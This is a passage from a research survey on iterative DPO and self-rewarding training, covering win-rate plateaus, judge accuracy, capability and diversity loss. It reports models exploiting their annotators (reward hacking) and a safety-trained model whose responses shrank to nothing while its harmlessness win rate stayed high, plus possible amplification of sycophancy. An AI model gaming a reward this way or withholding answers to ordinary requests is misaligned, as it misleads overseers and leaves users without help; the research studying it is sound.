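Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, ran self-labelled training for three rounds on two models that had already been through DPO on UltraFeedback. Their method, DICE, labels responses by the model's log-ratios, with the previous round's model as the reference. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses, and the ones with the highest and lowest log-ratios became the chosen and rejected responses. The baseline used the scoring prompt from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* instead, without first training the model to judge. The table gives LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

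| Model and labelling method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, DICE | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% | 14.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, prompted judge | 12.7% | 15.4% | 14.1% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, DICE | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 20.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, prompted judge | 18.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% |

In the third round, DICE lost almost 7 points on both models, most of its earlier gains. The prompted judge lost 4.9 points on Llama, ending below the starting checkpoint, but hardly changed on Zephyr, where it had peaked after one round. Sampling error can explain differences of up to about 4 points at these win rates, so the three larger drops are probably real. DICE's raw win rates also fell by about 5 points on each model, so the length correction did not cause its drops.

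A second round of training on the same labelled UltraFeedback pairs cut Zephyr's LC win rate from 13.4% to 5.0%, although Llama's rose slightly. Some of the third-round drop may therefore come from repeating DPO rather than from self-labelling.

### Why progress stops

Chen and colleagues suspect that reusing the same prompts in every round caused the drop. Wang and colleagues' study of Temporal Self-Rewarding provides some support. Its ordinary self-rewarding baseline used new prompts in each round, and on Llama-3.1-8B the baseline's LC win rate rose from 13.3% to 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9% over four rounds. However, these models had only been through SFT, which included training as a judge. A direct test would be to run DICE once with fresh prompts and once with repeated ones.

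A second possible cause is that a model's best and worst responses become too similar. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score both responses in each pair, and the average gap shrank ninefold over the four rounds. They also prove that this can weaken training. A DPO update is proportional to

$$\nabla\log p(y_w) - \nabla\log p(y_l)$$

which is the direction that makes the chosen response more likely minus the direction that makes the rejected one more likely. The size of this difference is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses. If the representations become identical, the update disappears.

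This explains a plateau better than a drop, since a model that receives no updates does not get worse. It also did not stop progress in their experiment, where the baseline improved by 2.4 points in the last round. A small gap could still cause a drop by making labels less accurate. For example, if the true gap is 1.8 points and the judge's comparison has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the label is right about 96% of the time. If the gap shrinks ninefold, to 0.2 points, the label is right only about 58% of the time.

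Experiments that replace the judge provide evidence that judging errors matter. Wang and colleagues got better results with AutoJ-13B, an external judging model, than with the model's own scores, both for ordinary self-rewarding and for their own method. AutoJ-6B did about as well as self-judging. In the DICE study, Chen and colleagues found that the log-ratios matched GPT-4o's judgements on 69.8% of 500 pairs, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data. They measured this only in the first round, so it is unclear whether the labels had become less accurate by the third.

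### Remedies for plateaus

Most of the benefit of Temporal Self-Rewarding came from taking rejected responses from the original SFT model. This step alone raised the LC win rate after four rounds from 19.9% to 25.7%, while the full method reached 27.9% after two longer rounds. This is a little surprising, because responses from an old model are less on-policy. A clear difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses may have mattered more than staying on-policy.

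*CREAM*, by Wang and colleagues, addresses errors in the model's judgments of its own responses. The method compares the model's ranking of its responses with the ranking from the previous round's model, and relies less on the labels when the two disagree. After the second round, average accuracy on five tests was 81.7% for Llama-3 and 48.8% for Llama-2, compared with 80.7% and 40.1% for the self-rewarding baseline. The check prevented nearly all of the 9-point fall that Llama-2 had under the baseline, but it did not produce a gain. Using an external reward model for the check gave 81.6% and 50.2%, so the previous round's model worked about as well on Llama-3 and slightly worse on Llama-2.

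DICE has two safeguards of its own. It penalises length and mixes in some of the original UltraFeedback pairs. Without these safeguards, the responses it chose averaged 1,031 characters longer than the ones it rejected. The length penalty removed this gap and raised Zephyr's first-round LC win rate from 13.3% to 18.9%. With the penalty in place, mixing in the original pairs made almost no difference to Zephyr in the first round, but it raised the best score over two rounds from 18.9% to 20.7%. Neither safeguard prevented the third-round drop.

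### High win rates with falling accuracy

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested whether a model can lose general ability while its win rate rises. They used online DPO to train four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, with annotators ranging from a small, weak reward model based on DeBERTa to GPT-5. The same annotator judged the win rate against the SFT checkpoint, so a high score could mean only that the model had learned to exploit the annotator. The researchers therefore also measured the change in average accuracy on a set of standard benchmarks.

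They also compared two ways of choosing which pairs to label. Random selection picks any two of the model's responses. Active selection looks for prompts on which the model is most uncertain, then for the pairs with the largest difference in log-ratio. The table shows results for harmlessness training with the DeBERTa annotator, as the mean and standard deviation over three seeds:

| Model | Pair selection | Win rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
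|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Random | 73.7% ± 38.7 | −11.5 ± 16.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Active | 96.5% ± 0.3 | −0.9 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Random | 97.9% ± 1.3 | −5.3 ± 1.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Active | 96.7% ± 1.4 | −2.1 ± 0.9 |
| Gemma-2B | Random | 78.9% ± 32.3 | −12.4 ± 14.1 |
| Gemma-2B | Active | 97.4% ± 0.4 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |

Oh and colleagues report that win rates often exceeded 90% while accuracy fell by more than 10 points. The averages are more mixed. In the two rows with an average accuracy loss above 10 points, the spread is so wide that one run probably lost about 30 points while the other two lost little. One run in each of these rows must also have had a low win rate, and it may have been the run with the large loss. The Qwen3 result with random selection is firmer evidence because it combines win rates near 98% with an accuracy loss of about 5 points and varies little between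 seeds.

A stronger annotator did not always prevent a collapse. With Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy stayed stable in harmlessness training. On UltraFeedback prompts, however, Gemma-2B with random selection lost an average of 9.6 points (standard deviation 17.1). One of the three runs had probably collapsed, but this did not show in the win rates, which stayed close to 53% in all three. Such collapses are an extreme form of overoptimisation.

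Active selection rarely improved the win rate. With GPT-5 as annotator and Qwen2.5-7B as the model, random selection won 54.7% of comparisons with the SFT checkpoint and active selection won 49.0%. Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle, compared with 9 for random selection. Its main advantage was stability in harmlessness training, where it prevented Gemma-2B's collapses with both DeBERTa and Beaver, a safety reward model. This protection was unreliable. Even with active selection, Gemma-2B lost 9.4 points on average on UltraFeedback with the Skywork annotator. Oh and colleagues tested only one form of active selection and no model above 7 billion parameters.

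### Individual benchmarks and their average

To detect lost abilities, researchers run the same fixed-answer benchmarks before and after preference training, with the same prompts and scoring rules. They score the responses with a program or an answer key, so an answer doesn't score higher for being longer or more polished.

Different types of benchmark can detect different losses. Researchers often score multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options, without asking it to write anything, so a model that no longer writes usable answers could still do well. Tests such as GSM8K and HumanEval, a coding benchmark, require a written solution, but their scores can also fall because the model has changed its answer format.

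An average over several benchmarks can hide a loss in one of them. When Xiang and colleagues applied Self-Steering Optimization to Qwen2-7B-Instruct, its LC win rate rose from 19.5% to 36.5%, but its GSM8K score fell:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 51.4 | 51.4 |
| GSM8K | 81.0 | 78.5 |
| MATH | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| MMLU | 71.0 | 71.2 |
| Average | 60.9 | 61.3 |

The average rose by about half a point because the gain on MATH outweighed the loss on GSM8K. The 2.5-point fall on GSM8K's 1,319 problems is within the sampling error for two independent tests, though a problem-by-problem comparison might show that it is real. The simpler method, PBAA, lowered the same model's GSM8K score by 2.9 points, while UltraFeedback raised it by 1.3, which suggests that the self-made pairs had some effect. The loss was specific to this checkpoint, since SSO raised GSM8K scores on the other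 three.

An average can also hide larger losses on individual benchmarks. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on human-labelled pairs about helpfulness. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 5.4 points. It lost 9.9 points on IFEval and 8.6 on GSM8K, but 2.6 on MMLU and 2.1 on ARC-Challenge, a science test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost 6.0 points on IFEval and almost nothing on GSM8K. People labelled these pairs, so such losses are not specific to automated methods.

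*Rethinking DPO* (2025) observed that when DPO made both responses in a pair less likely, probability shifted to responses outside the training data. This shift could affect tasks unrelated to the preference pairs, and so may be one way models lose capabilities.

Kim and colleagues reduced the losses by training on only 5% of the pairs. Their method, BALIGN, avoids pairs in which the starting model already strongly favours one response, pairs whose responses differ greatly in length, and pairs whose vocabulary resembles that of general benchmarks. On Llama, it reduced the average loss from 5.4 points to 0.9. A random 5% of the pairs reduced the loss to 2.1 points, so most of the improvement came from using less data.

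BALIGN also raised accuracy on held-out preference pairs by 4.6 points, compared with 3.8 for the full dataset and 3.2 for the random subset. This accuracy is the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. It may not reflect the quality of the model's writing, since Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between a similar measure and win rate for DPO. The full-data run made three passes at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, which is high for DPO on a model of this size, so fewer passes or a lower rate might have reduced the capability loss without discarding any pairs.

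Repeated training can raise accuracy slightly instead of reducing it. In the Temporal Self-Rewarding experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding raised GSM8K accuracy from 53.0% to 55.0% and HumanEval from 22.0% to 23.8%. The temporal method reached 56.3% and 26.2%.

### Safety scores and silent models

A model can score well on harmlessness by ceasing to give useful answers. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with the Beaver reward model, its average response on 16 test prompts shrank from 206 characters to 59 after 200 steps. By step 500, all 16 responses were empty, yet the model's win rate against the SFT checkpoint was above 70%. An empty response contains nothing harmful, so a judge focused on safety may rate it above an attempted answer.

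In another collapsed run, Llama-3.2-3B generated fluent text unrelated to the prompt. When asked what naphthalene does, it responded with a remark about an election. Safety tests therefore need to include ordinary requests as well as harmful ones, and someone needs to read a sample of the responses.

Repeated rounds could also amplify an unwanted trait a model already has. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested this by repeatedly fine-tuning models on generated documents and found that amplification was rare. In its examples for misalignment and "bliss", the trait grew only with a sample size of 30 and stayed level or faded with larger samples.

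Preference optimisation may carry a greater risk than training on documents. The paper points out that users may favour sycophancy or emotional warmth, and that their tastes may drift towards what models already do. If developers keep training on such preferences, each round could strengthen these traits. An AI annotator with a stable bias could have the same effect, and if the judge shared that bias, the change would appear as an improvement in win rate.

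### Less varied responses

A benchmark that scores one response per prompt cannot detect whether a model gives nearly the same response every time. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested for this in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, using 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt across 15 tasks and calculated how much the responses differed in meaning. The models' preference data came largely from the rule that pairs a large model's response with a small model's, so the results apply directly to automated preference optimisation.

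DPO's effect on diversity depended on the training that preceded it. In the Instruct version, SFT removed 38% of the base model's diversity and DPO another 23%. In the Think version, which learned to reason from the outputs of two other models, SFT removed 62% and DPO only 4%. After a final stage of reinforcement learning, both versions retained a little over a third of the original diversity. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, although the Think version also had less diversity left for DPO to remove.

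In story-writing, a high win rate can hide this loss. The final models' stories won more than 97% of comparisons with the base model's, but their diversity fell by 63%, from 6.9 to about 2.6 on a scale where 16 identical stories score 1 and 16 completely different stories score 16. A measure of vocabulary would not have detected this change, because the Think model's vocabulary became more varied even as its stories became more alike.

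Losing diversity is not always bad, since a model that stops making mistakes also gives fewer different answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from a narrowing of good answers by comparing only correct responses. On IFEval, 83% of the diversity loss remained, so most of it was narrowing. On MBPP, a coding test, only 38% remained.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) explains why DPO can narrow a model's responses even when every label is accurate. Suppose 60% of people prefer phrase A to phrase B, and the starting model uses both equally often. The phrases' Bradley-Terry scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. DPO divides this difference by $\beta$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the ideal trained model uses A about 58 times as often as B, or 98% of the time. If the next round uses this model as its reference and the preferences stay the same, it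 multiplies the ratio by about 58 again.

*IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (2026) found a similar trend over successive updates to a deployed model, which suggests opening messages to users and learns from candidates scored by a ranking model. The latest ranking model rated versions trained on more recent data as more useful, but their suggestions gradually became less diverse. The paper attributes this to the ranking model's focus on a narrower set of popular interests.

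However, training can also increase diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models' responses are more varied than the target text, and that SFT can correct both too much and too little diversity. A fall in diversity is therefore easier to interpret when researchers also report how varied good human responses to the same prompts are.
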